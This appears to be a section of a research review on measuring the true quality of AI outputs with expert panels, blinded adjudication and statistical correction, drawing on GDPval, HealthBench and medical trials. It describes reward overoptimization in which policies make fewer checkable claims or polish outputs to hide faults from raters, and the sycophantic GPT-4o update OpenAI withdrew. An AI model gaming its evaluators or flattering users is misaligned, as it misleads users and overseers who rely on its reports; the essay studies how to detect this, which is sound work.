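Researchers can extend the method a little by checking the parts of a long report that have definite answers, such as its calculations, dates and quotations. This measures accuracy on those parts, but not whether the report asked the right question or omitted something important. If the checks also influence training, the policy may learn to make fewer checkable claims. Its accuracy score would then rise while covering less of the report, so researchers should record the number of checkable claims as well as the share that are correct.

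## Expert panels given far more time

When a task has no answer key, specialists can judge the outputs. They get hours per output instead of minutes, work with the source material and their usual professional tools, and write down their reasons. Wen and colleagues describe this as the typical way to establish true quality but too expensive for training. QuALITY's untimed readers were a modest version of such a panel.

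### How a panel judges professional work

The largest published example is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into tasks, each with a request, any reference files and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabeled products, one of them made by a person. They ranked the products and explained their ranking in writing. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human version in 47.6% of comparisons.

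A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a GDPval task, and an expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes. Wen and colleagues' raters had three to ten minutes. The extra time makes a full overoptimization curve expensive. With five policies, 250 outputs from each and three experts per output, the reviews would take about 6,800 hours at 109 minutes each. They would cost roughly $320,000 at the $86 per review that Patwardhan and colleagues estimate from median wages. GDPval compared finished models, not one policy at several optimization distances.

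According to the written reasons, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions. Other experts rated how serious GPT-5's losses were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". A win rate counts all these losses equally, so it can stay the same while dangerous errors become more common.

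### What expertise adds and what time adds

An expert panel differs from ordinary raters in knowledge, time and materials. To separate their effects, a study would need experts and non-experts who each judge some outputs quickly and others slowly. Wen and colleagues list the lack of raters with varying ability as a limitation. None of the studies in this section runs the full comparison on an optimized policy, though some vary one factor.

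GPQA comes closest to isolating expertise. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later recognized as flawed. Guessing would give 25%. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than 30 minutes per question on average.

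The gap exists partly because the writers were looking for questions that outsiders could not answer. It is even less informative for GPQA Diamond, the widely used subset of 198 questions, which includes a question only if both expert checkers got it right and most non-experts got it wrong. Those experts therefore score 100% on the subset by construction. GPQA also asked people to answer questions, whereas a panel judges answers that someone else has written and argued for.

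People who claim expertise may be no more accurate than those who don't. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%, those who did not scored 69.0%, and local students with relevant training scored 80.8%. According to the paper, the recruitment site may not have made clear what kind of expertise it meant. GDPval's organizers relied on interviews, background checks and a quiz rather than on self-described expertise.

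Medicine provides more evidence, though much of it doesn't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of a second look. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites a study in which specialist neuroradiologists re-read scans that general radiologists had already interpreted, and found major discrepancies in 13% of them. In another study Brady cites, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal scans and had major disagreements with their colleagues' earlier reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. Without a second reading by general radiologists for comparison, we can't attribute the 13% to specialist knowledge.

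The evidence on time alone is weaker. *Computed tomographic colonography* examined how long radiologists spent on bowel scans they called normal, which was about half an hour on average. Those who took longer found slightly more polyps, with detection about 1% higher for each 16% of extra time. If that relationship held over a wider range, doubling the time would add roughly 5%. But nobody assigned the reading times, so the slower radiologists may simply have been more careful. Brady reports that errors in reading body scans increase substantially when radiologists read more than 20 cases a day, but a heavy workload brings fatigue as well as haste.

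People with no time limit made the judgments behind Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward model, yet false approval rose about as much as with the reward model trained on casual online votes. The task-specific model was not given the passage, though, so this is weak evidence about what untimed people would have approved.

Giving experts more source material had a modest effect in the one study that changed nothing else. Five radiologists in Brady's review read the same X-rays twice, five months apart, and their accuracy rose from 77% without clinical information to 80% with it.

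The evidence that expertise improves judgments is therefore stronger than the evidence that extra time does, at least where a judgment depends on specialized knowledge. Time probably matters more when any competent person would recognize the fault once they reached it, as with a wrong cell in a large spreadsheet, but none of these studies tests that directly.

### How often experts agree

Pairs of GDPval graders agreed 70.8% of the time on average. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict H as 1 if the model wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses, then average 1 − |H₁ − H₂| over pairs of graders. Graders who chose win or loss at random with equal probability, and never a tie, would average 50%. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated its version above the human one 23% of the time.

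Physicians disagree at a similar rate about health advice. HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, contains 5,000 conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). An AI model applies the criteria, and OpenAI compared its verdicts with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a response met a criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and in 22.5% of cases the verdicts conflicted. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people passing criteria at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so the observed agreement of about 78% is only about 13 percentage points above chance.

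Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case, a share that also includes any day-to-day inconsistency in a physician's own judgments. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

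Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of physicians disagreeing by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Giving a panel complete information is therefore worthwhile, but these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation. They also found no benefit from physicians judging within their own specialty. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

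Narrower questions produce far more agreement. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) built 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, maps, scans and charts. Each task took its author three to eight hours, including time to write an average of 71 pass/fail criteria that state the expected value or property. For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently checked one model's work against the more important criteria, without knowing which model it was, and gave a written reason for each verdict. Their agreement was 99.8%.

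The MKA experts answered easier questions than GDPval's experts did, such as whether a figure matched a stated value, but they were not better judges. The rubric determined how strengths were weighed against weaknesses. If the rubric contains a mistake, all three experts will repeat it and still agree. The rubric's writer also sets the criteria before seeing any model's work, so a serious fault that nobody anticipated may not affect the score.

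AI judges now do some of this work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used them to score GDPval tasks, and in a consistency check three small models gave the same verdict in 72% to 77% of comparisons. That is slightly above the agreement rate for human experts, but the two studies calculate agreement differently. Models trained on similar data may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

### How disagreement flattens the curve

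Disagreement limits how much of a real difference the panel's average can show. Suppose that each grader picks the better of two products with probability a, and that graders make mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

P = a² + (1 − a)².

Solving for a gives the factor s − f by which errors shrink a gain (Youden's index):

s − f = 2a − 1 = √(2P − 1).

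Ignoring ties, GDPval's agreement rate of P = 70.8% gives an a of 0.82 and a factor of 0.64. A policy whose work was better than the human version every time would win only 82% of comparisons, and a true gain of 10 points would appear as 6.4. The required sample size is multiplied by 1/(2P − 1), or about 2.4.

If agreement stays the same throughout optimization, the curve keeps its shape and its peak. But experts tend to agree less as the products they compare become closer in quality. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Part of this second pattern is arithmetic, because the study measured quality by the same votes as agreement, but a smaller effect remained when it left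 out each case's own votes.

In a hypothetical example, the policy's true win rate against a fixed human reference rises from 60% to 80% during optimization, while agreement falls.

| True win rate | Agreement between graders | s − f | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 0.71 | 57% |
| 70% | 65% | 0.55 | 61% |
| 80% | 58% | 0.40 | 62% |

A real gain of 20 points appears as a gain of 5, nearly all of it in the first step. Someone fitting a curve to the last column would conclude that improvement had almost stopped. At 50% agreement the factor is zero, so the measured win rate is 50% whatever the policy does. Because of this *agreement ceiling*, adding graders of the same kind makes the average more precise but does not restore the lost slope.

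Even when the factor does not change, small differences between neighboring policies are hard to distinguish from noise. If a grader comparing two policies' outputs side by side picks the better policy's output 54% of the time, detecting the difference takes around 1,200 comparisons.

Measuring the experts' agreement separately for each policy helps to interpret a plateau. If agreement falls from earlier policies to later ones, the ceiling may have caused the plateau. If agreement holds steady, a real plateau is more likely, though errors the experts share can also keep agreement high.

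*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for companies testing AI systems, sets a minimum. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Below 0.6, the company revises the rubric and does not use the score. By the figures above, both GDPval and HealthBench come out at roughly 0.4. A strict cutoff would therefore exclude the broad judgments for which panels are most needed, and push researchers towards narrow criteria like MKA's.

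The protocol calls for about 196 outputs for a gap of 5 points at a pass rate near 85%. That sample gives a margin of error of 5 points around a single pass rate, but comparing two policies needs a larger one. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 80% requires about 900 outputs from each policy.

### Combining the experts' verdicts

A panel also needs a rule for turning several verdicts into one. Suppose that three experts each catch 60% of hidden errors, and that their misses are independent. Under majority rule, an error is caught when at least two of them notice it:

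3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%.

If one flag is enough to reject an output, an error survives only when all three miss it:

1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%.

If the experts all miss the same errors, the second and third add nothing, and every rule stays at 60%.

The one-flag rule also increases false alarms. The last column below assumes each expert wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, independently of the others.

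| Rule | Errors caught, independent misses | Errors caught, identical misses | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 64.8% | 60% | 2.8% |
| One flag suffices | 93.6% | 60% | 27.1% |

If 30 of 100 outputs contain a hidden error, the one-flag rule rejects about 28 of those 30 and 19 of the 70 sound ones. Majority rule rejects about 19 of the wrong outputs and 2 of the sound ones.

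A constant rate of false alarms only flattens the overoptimization curve. Changes in how much the experts' misses overlap are more dangerous, because they make the false pass rate drift during training, which moves the curve's peak. As training makes errors in shared blind spots more common, misses that were independent at the start may come to overlap. The false pass rate would then climb from 6.4% towards 40% under the one-flag rule, but only from 35.2% towards 40% under majority rule. The one-flag rule catches more errors at every stage, but its false pass rate can drift much further.

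Majority rule makes experts worse at detecting the best-hidden errors, because it improves detection only when each expert catches more than half of them. If three experts each independently catch 40%, a majority catches 35.2%, while the one-flag rule catches 78.4%. *EnterpriseVal* uses two graders and brings in a third to adjudicate. If the third steps in only when the first two disagree, and judges independently, the result is the same as majority rule, but the third grader reviews fewer items.

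Studies of radiologists confirm the general pattern with real experts. In *Potential of a Non-Contrast-Enhanced Abbreviated MRI Screening Protocol (NC-AMRI) in High-Risk Patients*, three readers looked for liver cancer in 215 patients, 36 of whom had it. A majority vote found 35 of the 36 cases, as many as the best reader. It also cleared 87% of the patients without liver cancer, while individual readers cleared 72% to 91%. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that a majority vote beat the best single reader only when the readers were similarly skilled, so a researcher with one outstanding expert may do better to rely on that person.

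A panel can set its threshold at any number of votes, not just one or a majority. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, the average radiologist caught 76% of cancers on mammograms and raised a false alarm on 34% of cancer-free mammograms. The researchers used half of the mammograms to choose how many votes a positive result needed, then tested that threshold on the other half. Depending on the threshold, groups could catch more cancers than the average radiologist at the same false alarm rate, or catch as many cancers with fewer false alarms. A panel can tune its threshold the same way if it has some outputs whose correctness is already known.

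In the lung-screening study *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, radiologists read scans with and without marks from a radiographer, a technician trained to spot nodules. With the marks, they found 90.8% of nodules instead of 77.5%, but false positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. The one radiologist who already found 89% alone gained almost nothing from the marks.

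### The GPT-4o update

Experts and ordinary users gave different signals about the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before launch, automated tests and A/B tests with users generally looked good, but some in-house experts, who spend significant time talking to each new model, had doubts.

The testers had not identified the fault. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test before launch measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had to choose between numbers that favored the update and a vague objection it could not quantify. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

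Two days after completing the launch, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and began the full rollback the next day. OpenAI said in its first public statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to the later account, the reward signal from users' ratings and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

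The case supports giving experts time, because they noticed something that user ratings did not show. It also illustrates the problem of combining verdicts. Only some testers objected, so a majority vote might have discarded the warning, whereas a rule that any single objection blocks a launch would have stopped this one. But OpenAI's accounts concern a launch that went wrong and contain no figures on how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so the false alarm rate of such a rule is unknown.

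OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy. The testers' reports might have carried more weight if OpenAI had asked them the same questions about the old and new versions and collected their answers as a score with written reasons.

### What experts miss

An expert panel cannot detect an error that the whole field shares. If a profession holds a false belief, its members will approve outputs that repeat it and may reject one that corrects it. They will also agree with one another, so the error can't be detected from their level of agreement. Finding such errors takes evidence from outside the panel. In one study cited by Brady, autopsies on 100 intensive-care patients showed that doctors had missed major diagnoses in 26, and knowing the diagnosis might have changed the treatment in 16 of those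 cases.

This problem grows as models become better than the people who judge them. HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases, tests answers to questions from clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored higher than physicians who had unlimited time and web access. Physicians may still be able to judge such a model, because recognizing a good answer is usually easier than writing one. Their judgments are most doubtful where the model's answer differs from the one they would have given.

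Some evidence suggests that experts and models fail in different ways. *ARFBench* (2026) tested both on interpreting measurements from software failures. At least one expert was right on 46 of the 58 questions that GPT-5 got wrong, but no expert was right on the other 12. The models tended to lack domain knowledge or invent inconsistent answers, while the experts misread fine details or instructions. A gold measure needs to make different errors from the model it checks, but these experts worked out their own answers and did not have to resist a persuasive wrong one.

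Good presentation influences experts as well as ordinary raters. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long prompt telling it to check its work, mostly the layout, before submitting. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, black squares disappeared from its PDFs, and its win rate with experts rose by 5 points. A more readable document is a real improvement for a client, but if true quality means correct content, some of that gain may be spurious, and the experiment does not show how much. Claude Opus 4.1, the overall leader, stood out for appearance, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy.

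Asking experts to score correctness separately from presentation should reduce this influence, but it cannot remove it if polish makes the experts less suspicious. HealthBench Professional automatically adjusts its scores for one aspect of presentation, response length, which *InclusionMed* (2026) notes can influence automated evaluations.

Experts also overlook things in plain view when they are looking for something else. In an experiment that Brady describes, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. A long checklist could have the same effect on a panel by drawing attention away from anything not listed.

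A related habit is to stop searching after the first finding, which accounted for 22% of 1,269 radiology errors in another study that Brady cites. This matters when experts rate severity or count errors, because they can stop at an obvious minor fault and miss a worse one, but it does no harm when one serious fault is enough to reject an output.

### Fixed time and longer outputs

Even generous time limits become inadequate if optimization makes faults harder to find. Suppose that a wrong output contains one hidden fault, that an expert has T hours, and that finding the fault takes τ hours on average, with the same chance of success in each remaining minute. The probability of missing it is then

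f = e^(−T/τ).

Longer outputs raise τ because there is more to search. Polish raises it too, because clumsy wording, inconsistent figures and broken formatting help an expert decide where to look. If a policy removes these clues but leaves the underlying mistake, the expert has to search everywhere.

The table gives the false pass rate for a budget of two hours. The panels consist of three experts who search independently.

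| Average time to find the fault | One expert | Majority of three | One flag suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 37% | 31% | 5% |
| 4 hours | 61% | 66% | 22% |
| 8 hours | 78% | 87% | 47% |

If optimization moves the policy's wrong outputs from the first row to the last, the false pass rate rises under every rule, even though the experts work just as hard. Measured quality can then keep rising after true quality has peaked. Under the one-flag rule, three experts with two hours each are equivalent to one expert with six hours only if they do not all search the same places.

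Keeping f constant requires T to grow in proportion to τ. Setting the time limit per page instead of per output would compensate for length, as would asking every policy for outputs of the same length. Neither would compensate for polish, which can make a fault harder to find without making the output longer.

New experts can check whether the usual review time, T, is long enough by spending twice as long on a random sample of each policy's outputs. Doubling T squares the false pass rate, so a rate of 37% falls to 14% and a rate of 78% falls to 61%. If the new experts reject many more of the optimized policy's outputs, and the false alarm rate has not risen, the original review time was too short. If they reject no more than before, the remaining faults are either rare or of a kind that more time does not help experts find. Planted errors can help distinguish these two cases.

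## Held-out adjudication of a sample of outputs

An expert panel with plenty of time is still a poor gold measure if the developer also uses its verdicts to improve the policy. Held-out adjudication rules out that use. The term refers to what the judges know and what happens to their verdicts, not to how skilled they are.

### Conditions for a held-out verdict

Verdicts must stay out of training, selection and tuning. A developer can break this rule without training on the verdicts, for example by reading the results and then rewriting the raters' instructions or choosing an earlier stopping point. The next measurement then needs a fresh sample, because reusing the old one can inflate the score.

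The judges must not know which policy produced an output or how the ordinary raters judged it. A judge who expects the newest policy to be better may judge its outputs more leniently, and one who knows that three people approved an answer may check it less carefully. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessment within 83 medical trials. When assessors knew which treatment a patient had received, the treatment's odds ratio looked about 14% more favorable. The effect depends on how subjective the assessment is, and judging the quality of an AI model's report is usually subjective. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* describes one analysis in which unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits by about 36% on subjective yes-or-no outcomes, and another that mixed objective and subjective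 outcomes and found almost no effect.

Removing the policy's name may not blind the judges, because optimized outputs often have a recognizable length or style. Experimenters can ask the judges after each verdict to guess which policy produced the output. If they guess better than chance, the blinding has partly failed.

Before anyone sees a result, the experimenters should also fix the rules, including the sample size, the definition of a correct output and the treatment of unclear cases. In its 2018 guidance on cancer trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a written charter before the study begins. The charter covers how reviewers will resolve disagreements and how auditors will check the process.

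Judges who meet all these conditions can still make the same mistakes as the raters. The risk depends on how much the two groups have in common.

| Judges | What they still share with the raters |
|---|---|
| Spare raters from the same pool | Instructions, time limit, background and evidence |
| Newly recruited judges under the same rules | Instructions, time limit and evidence |
| A separate body with its own rules | Evidence |
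| A separate body with other evidence | Only the question |

### Spare raters from the same pool

Choi and colleagues used a held-out average of human ratings as their gold measure, which is the least independent arrangement. Their formula for the gain, A√d + Bd, where d is the KL divergence itself, was accurate over the small range they checked. On one collection of summaries, optimization up to a KL of 0.10 (a distance of 0.32) raised the gold score by an average of 0.215, and the forecast was off by an average of 0.017. They make no forecast for stronger optimization.

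The formula for A explains how a bias that all the raters share affects such a curve. With r as the rating used for selection, σ its standard deviation and J the gold score,

A = √2 · Cov(J, r)/σ.

Suppose every rating is the sum of true quality, a shared bias (such as a liking for confident prose) and the rater's own noise, and the three are uncorrelated. The covariance is then the variance of true quality plus that of the shared bias. If the variance is 1 for quality and 0.5 each for bias and noise, the measured A is 1.5. Measured against true quality, it would be 1.0, so a third of the apparent initial gain comes from the bias. Averaging more raters into the gold score does not correct this, because averaging removes only the noise, which was not inflating A.

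Raters from one pool are likely to share biases because they follow the same instructions, have the same few minutes and usually come from similar backgrounds. If none of them has time to read the whole source, none will notice that a quotation is invented. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, most raters made more errors after the model was trained, so other raters from the same group would probably have approved many of the same wrong answers.

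Raters whose ratings were held out of reward model training can still detect a narrower problem. If approval rises among the raters who trained the reward model but not among the held-out raters, the policy has learned the first group's individual tastes.

### Labels with a common origin

An automated judge can fail to be independent of the model it judges even if its verdicts never enter training. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) shows this with models that outline vertebrae and discs on neck scans. The researchers trained one model only on outlines that experts had checked, and a second on a mixture of expert and machine-made outlines. The two models' training data overlapped. They then scored the second model's outlines of 76 new scans twice, once against the experts' outlines and once against the first model's.

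The score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The second model scored 0.897 against the experts and 0.973 against the first model. Its outlines were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the reference. Juni and colleagues explain that models trained on overlapping data make similar systematic errors, so each resembles the other more than it resembles the truth.

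Scores within patient groups also varied only about a quarter as much when the first model's outlines were the reference. The researchers ran 63 tests for differences in accuracy between patient groups. None was statistically significant when the expert outlines were the reference, but 11 were when the first model's outlines were, even though the largest gap between age groups had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.6. A reference that is too close to the model under test can therefore make a score look more precise as well as higher.

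An AI judge trained on the same human comparisons as the reward model could have this effect on an overoptimization curve. Juni and colleagues recommend being suspicious of any reference whose scores are both much higher and much less variable than those of experts.

### An independent panel with low agreement

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) found that replacing a convenient reference with an independent one changed their conclusion. They asked 51 high-school students to decide whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once on their own and once with suggestions from a deliberately imperfect AI classifier. The X-rays came from a public repository, and the classifier had been trained on other labels from the same repository. Measured against the repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the classifier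 to 65.3% with it (p = 0.002).

One radiologist and two radiologists in training then graded the X-rays without seeing the repository's labels, the classifier's predictions or the students' answers. They graded 23 of the 50 as indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a smaller gain that was not significant (p = 0.178).

The result changed mainly because the researchers left out the indeterminate cases, since the repository's labels also gave a gain that was not significant on the same 27 X-rays. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the panel exposed a false gain. When the researchers kept all 50 X-rays and counted the indeterminate ones as healthy, the gain almost disappeared. It was also not significant when they counted them as diseased.

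Much of the original gain had come from the indeterminate X-rays. By the repository's labels, seeing the classifier's suggestion improved the students' accuracy by 7.7 points on those X-rays and by 2.5 points on the rest. Since the panel could not determine the right answer for the indeterminate X-rays, the improvement there meant only that students had moved towards the repository's label.

The panel was not very reliable either. Its agreement before discussion, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.381 on whether a knee was diseased and 0.181 on the full five-grade scale. Some X-rays that had received identical sets of grades ended up with different consensus grades. This disagreement makes real gains look smaller, as with the agreement ceiling of expert panels, so it may have hidden part of the benefit. Baltay and colleagues do not say which reference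 was closer to the truth. Using an independent panel removes one source of error, but the panel's grades also have to be consistent enough to detect a gain.

Unclear cases need a rule because discarding them can create a false trend. Suppose judges accept 50% of the starting policy's outputs, reject 40% and find 10% unclear. For the optimized policy, they accept 50%, reject 25% and find 25% unclear. Among the clear cases, the pass rate rises from 56% to 67%, although the judges accepted the same share of outputs. The FDA warns against discarding unclear results in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). As one option, it suggests calculating the results twice, counting the unclear cases first as passes and then as failures. The pass rate would then be 50–60% for the starting policy and 50–75% for the optimized one.

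### Discussion among retina specialists

Adjudicators often settle disagreements by discussion instead of voting. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied the difference this makes for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that doctors grade on a five-point scale from photographs of the eye. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

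If the consensus is taken as correct, the individual specialists had detected between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote had detected 88.1%. The group recognized the other 11.9% only after discussion. Discussion lets a specialist who alone noticed a tiny bleed point it out to colleagues who would otherwise have outvoted them. But a persuasive specialist could also talk the others into a mistake, and the study had no outside evidence to check the consensus against.

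The better reference made real progress easier to see. Krause and colleagues trained models on images of increasing resolution and measured the chance that a model ranks an eye with mild or worse disease above a healthy one. Higher resolution raised this chance from 0.952 to 0.984 when the consensus was the reference, but improved it by only about 1% when the majority vote was the reference.

The researchers tuned their model on one set of 3,737 adjudicated photographs and held out a second set of 1,958, from different patients, for the final test. But specialists graded both sets under the same protocol, so a convention peculiar to that protocol could have influenced the tuning and then raised the test score.

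During the discussions, the specialists also agreed on more precise definitions of the grades. Judges of AI outputs may do the same. If they do, and they review all of one policy's outputs before starting on the next, they will judge the policies by different standards. Mixing the outputs in random order spreads the change in standards evenly across the policies.

### Blinded central review in cancer trials

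Cancer research has the most experience with separate judges. Many trials measure how long patients live before their tumors grow, as judged from scans. The patients' own doctors assess the scans first, often knowing who received the new drug. In blinded independent central review, radiologists elsewhere read the same scans without knowing who received the drug. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* found that 111 of 237 large trials with this type of outcome had used this kind of review.

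*Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials* (Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2023) compared the doctors' and central reviewers' assessments using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio divides the rate of tumor growth or death in the treated group by the rate in the control group, so lower values favor the drug. In trials where doctors knew the treatment, the central reviewers' ratio was 6.2% higher on average than the doctors', so the reviewers saw a slightly smaller benefit. In double-blind trials, where the doctors did not know, the difference was 1.4% and could easily be chance. Of 46 formally tested comparisons, five were statistically significant only by the doctors' assessment and one only by central review. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* describes a double-blind trial with a hazard ratio of 0.39 before central review and 0.40 after it.

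Lian and colleagues, who all worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, conclude that some trials could do without central review. The small differences are less reassuring for AI evaluation, because drug developers don't select cancer drugs for making scans look better to the treating doctor, while training on approval rewards whatever makes outputs look better to raters.

Generous grading distorts the rate within a single group more than a comparison between groups. Dello Russo and Navarra (2022), in *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, examined 20 smaller trials, most without a control group. The treating doctors reported a higher rate of tumor shrinkage than the central reviewers in 26 of 33 comparisons. In larger controlled trials, the doctors were too optimistic about both groups, and the estimated benefit hardly changed. An overoptimization curve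 also compares groups, in this case policies, so grading every policy equally generously distorts it little.

The FDA's guidance on cancer trials describes an auditing method that also suits AI experiments. Instead of reviewing every scan, central reviewers audit a random sample under a plan written in advance. If the audit cannot exclude bias, they review all the scans.

Central reviewers still depend on the same scans as the treating doctors. Records of when patients died don't depend on scans, and the FDA says that bias is not a factor in measuring survival. The closest equivalent for AI advice is whether the advice worked. In the simulated marketplace, for example, participants rated an assistant again after learning how their purchase had turned out. Such evidence can take a long time to arrive, and many outputs, such as summaries and essays, have no later outcome to check.

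### Correcting approval with a reviewed sample

Adjudicators can review only a small share of the outputs that ordinary raters judge. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two sources by using the reviewed sample to estimate how far approval is from the verdicts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the evaluation of language models as one application. In the version set out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate of quality is

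λ × (approval rate of the unreviewed outputs) + average of (verdict − λ × approval) over the reviewed outputs.

Verdict and approval are each 1 or 0 for a single output, and λ is the weight given to approval. With λ = 0, approval has no effect and the estimate is the pass rate of the reviewed sample. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if approval is badly biased, because the second term subtracts the error the first term adds.

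Suppose raters judge 2,000 outputs from an optimized policy and approve 80%. They also judge another 200 randomly chosen outputs from the same policy, which adjudicators then review. Of these 200, the adjudicators reject 40 (20%) that the raters approved and accept 4 (2%) that the raters rejected. With λ = 1, the estimate of quality is 80 − 20 + 2 = 62%. The table compares this policy with an invented starting policy, using samples of the same size.

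| | Starting policy | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 80% |
| Raters approve, adjudicators reject | 3% | 20% |
| Raters reject, adjudicators accept | 2% | 2% |
| Corrected estimate of quality | 59% | 62% |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 1.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Standard error of the reviewed sample alone | 3.5 points | 3.4 points |

For the optimized policy, the 2,000 ratings reduce the standard error only from 3.4 points to 3.2, which is about as much as 30 additional reviews would. Most of the corrected estimate's standard error comes from variation in (verdict − approval), which is −1 for 20% of the outputs, +1 for 2% and 0 for the rest. This difference has a variance of 0.188, not much less than the verdicts' variance of 0.236.

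The ratings help so little because approval no longer predicts the adjudicators' verdict well. The adjudicators accept only 75% of the outputs the raters approved, compared with 95% for the starting policy. For the starting policy, the same number of ratings is worth about 450 additional reviews. Ratings therefore save less work after optimization, when the researcher most needs to know the true quality, than before it.

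When approval is less informative, a smaller λ gives it less weight. For the optimized policy, the best value is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 3.0 points. Even an unlimited number of ratings could not lower it below 2.9. If approval were unrelated to the verdict, λ = 1 would raise the standard error to 4.5 points, which is worse than ignoring the ratings. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of reviews an experiment needs, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the ratings are uninformative. Treating the ratings as verdicts would make the planned sample too small.

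A simpler way to use the ratings is to group outputs by them before sampling. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) grouped outputs with similar scores from an automatic judge, reviewed the same proportion of each group, and averaged the results, weighting each group by its size. With ten groups, adding a prediction-powered correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00–5.27% in their main tests. The result is the same in the example, where reviewing 160 approved outputs and 40 rejected ones gives a standard error of about 3.0 points, with no λ to choose.

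Liu, Zou and colleagues also tested designs that allocated more reviews to some groups of outputs than to others. These designs sometimes helped, but they could increase the error when the proxy scores indicated high confidence and the human verdicts varied. This problem is likely with an optimized policy, because raters confidently approve many of its flawed outputs. They also found that more accurate estimates of each system's quality do not always make it easier to identify the best system, which matters to a researcher looking for the peak of the curve.

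Each policy needs its own reviewed sample. Applying the starting policy's correction of −1 point to the optimized policy would put its quality at 79% instead of 62%. With 200 reviews per policy, the rise in quality from 59% to 62% is too small to distinguish from chance, but the gap between approval and quality grows from 1 point to 18, an increase of nearly five standard errors. Detecting that the gap has grown therefore takes far fewer reviews than finding where quality peaks.

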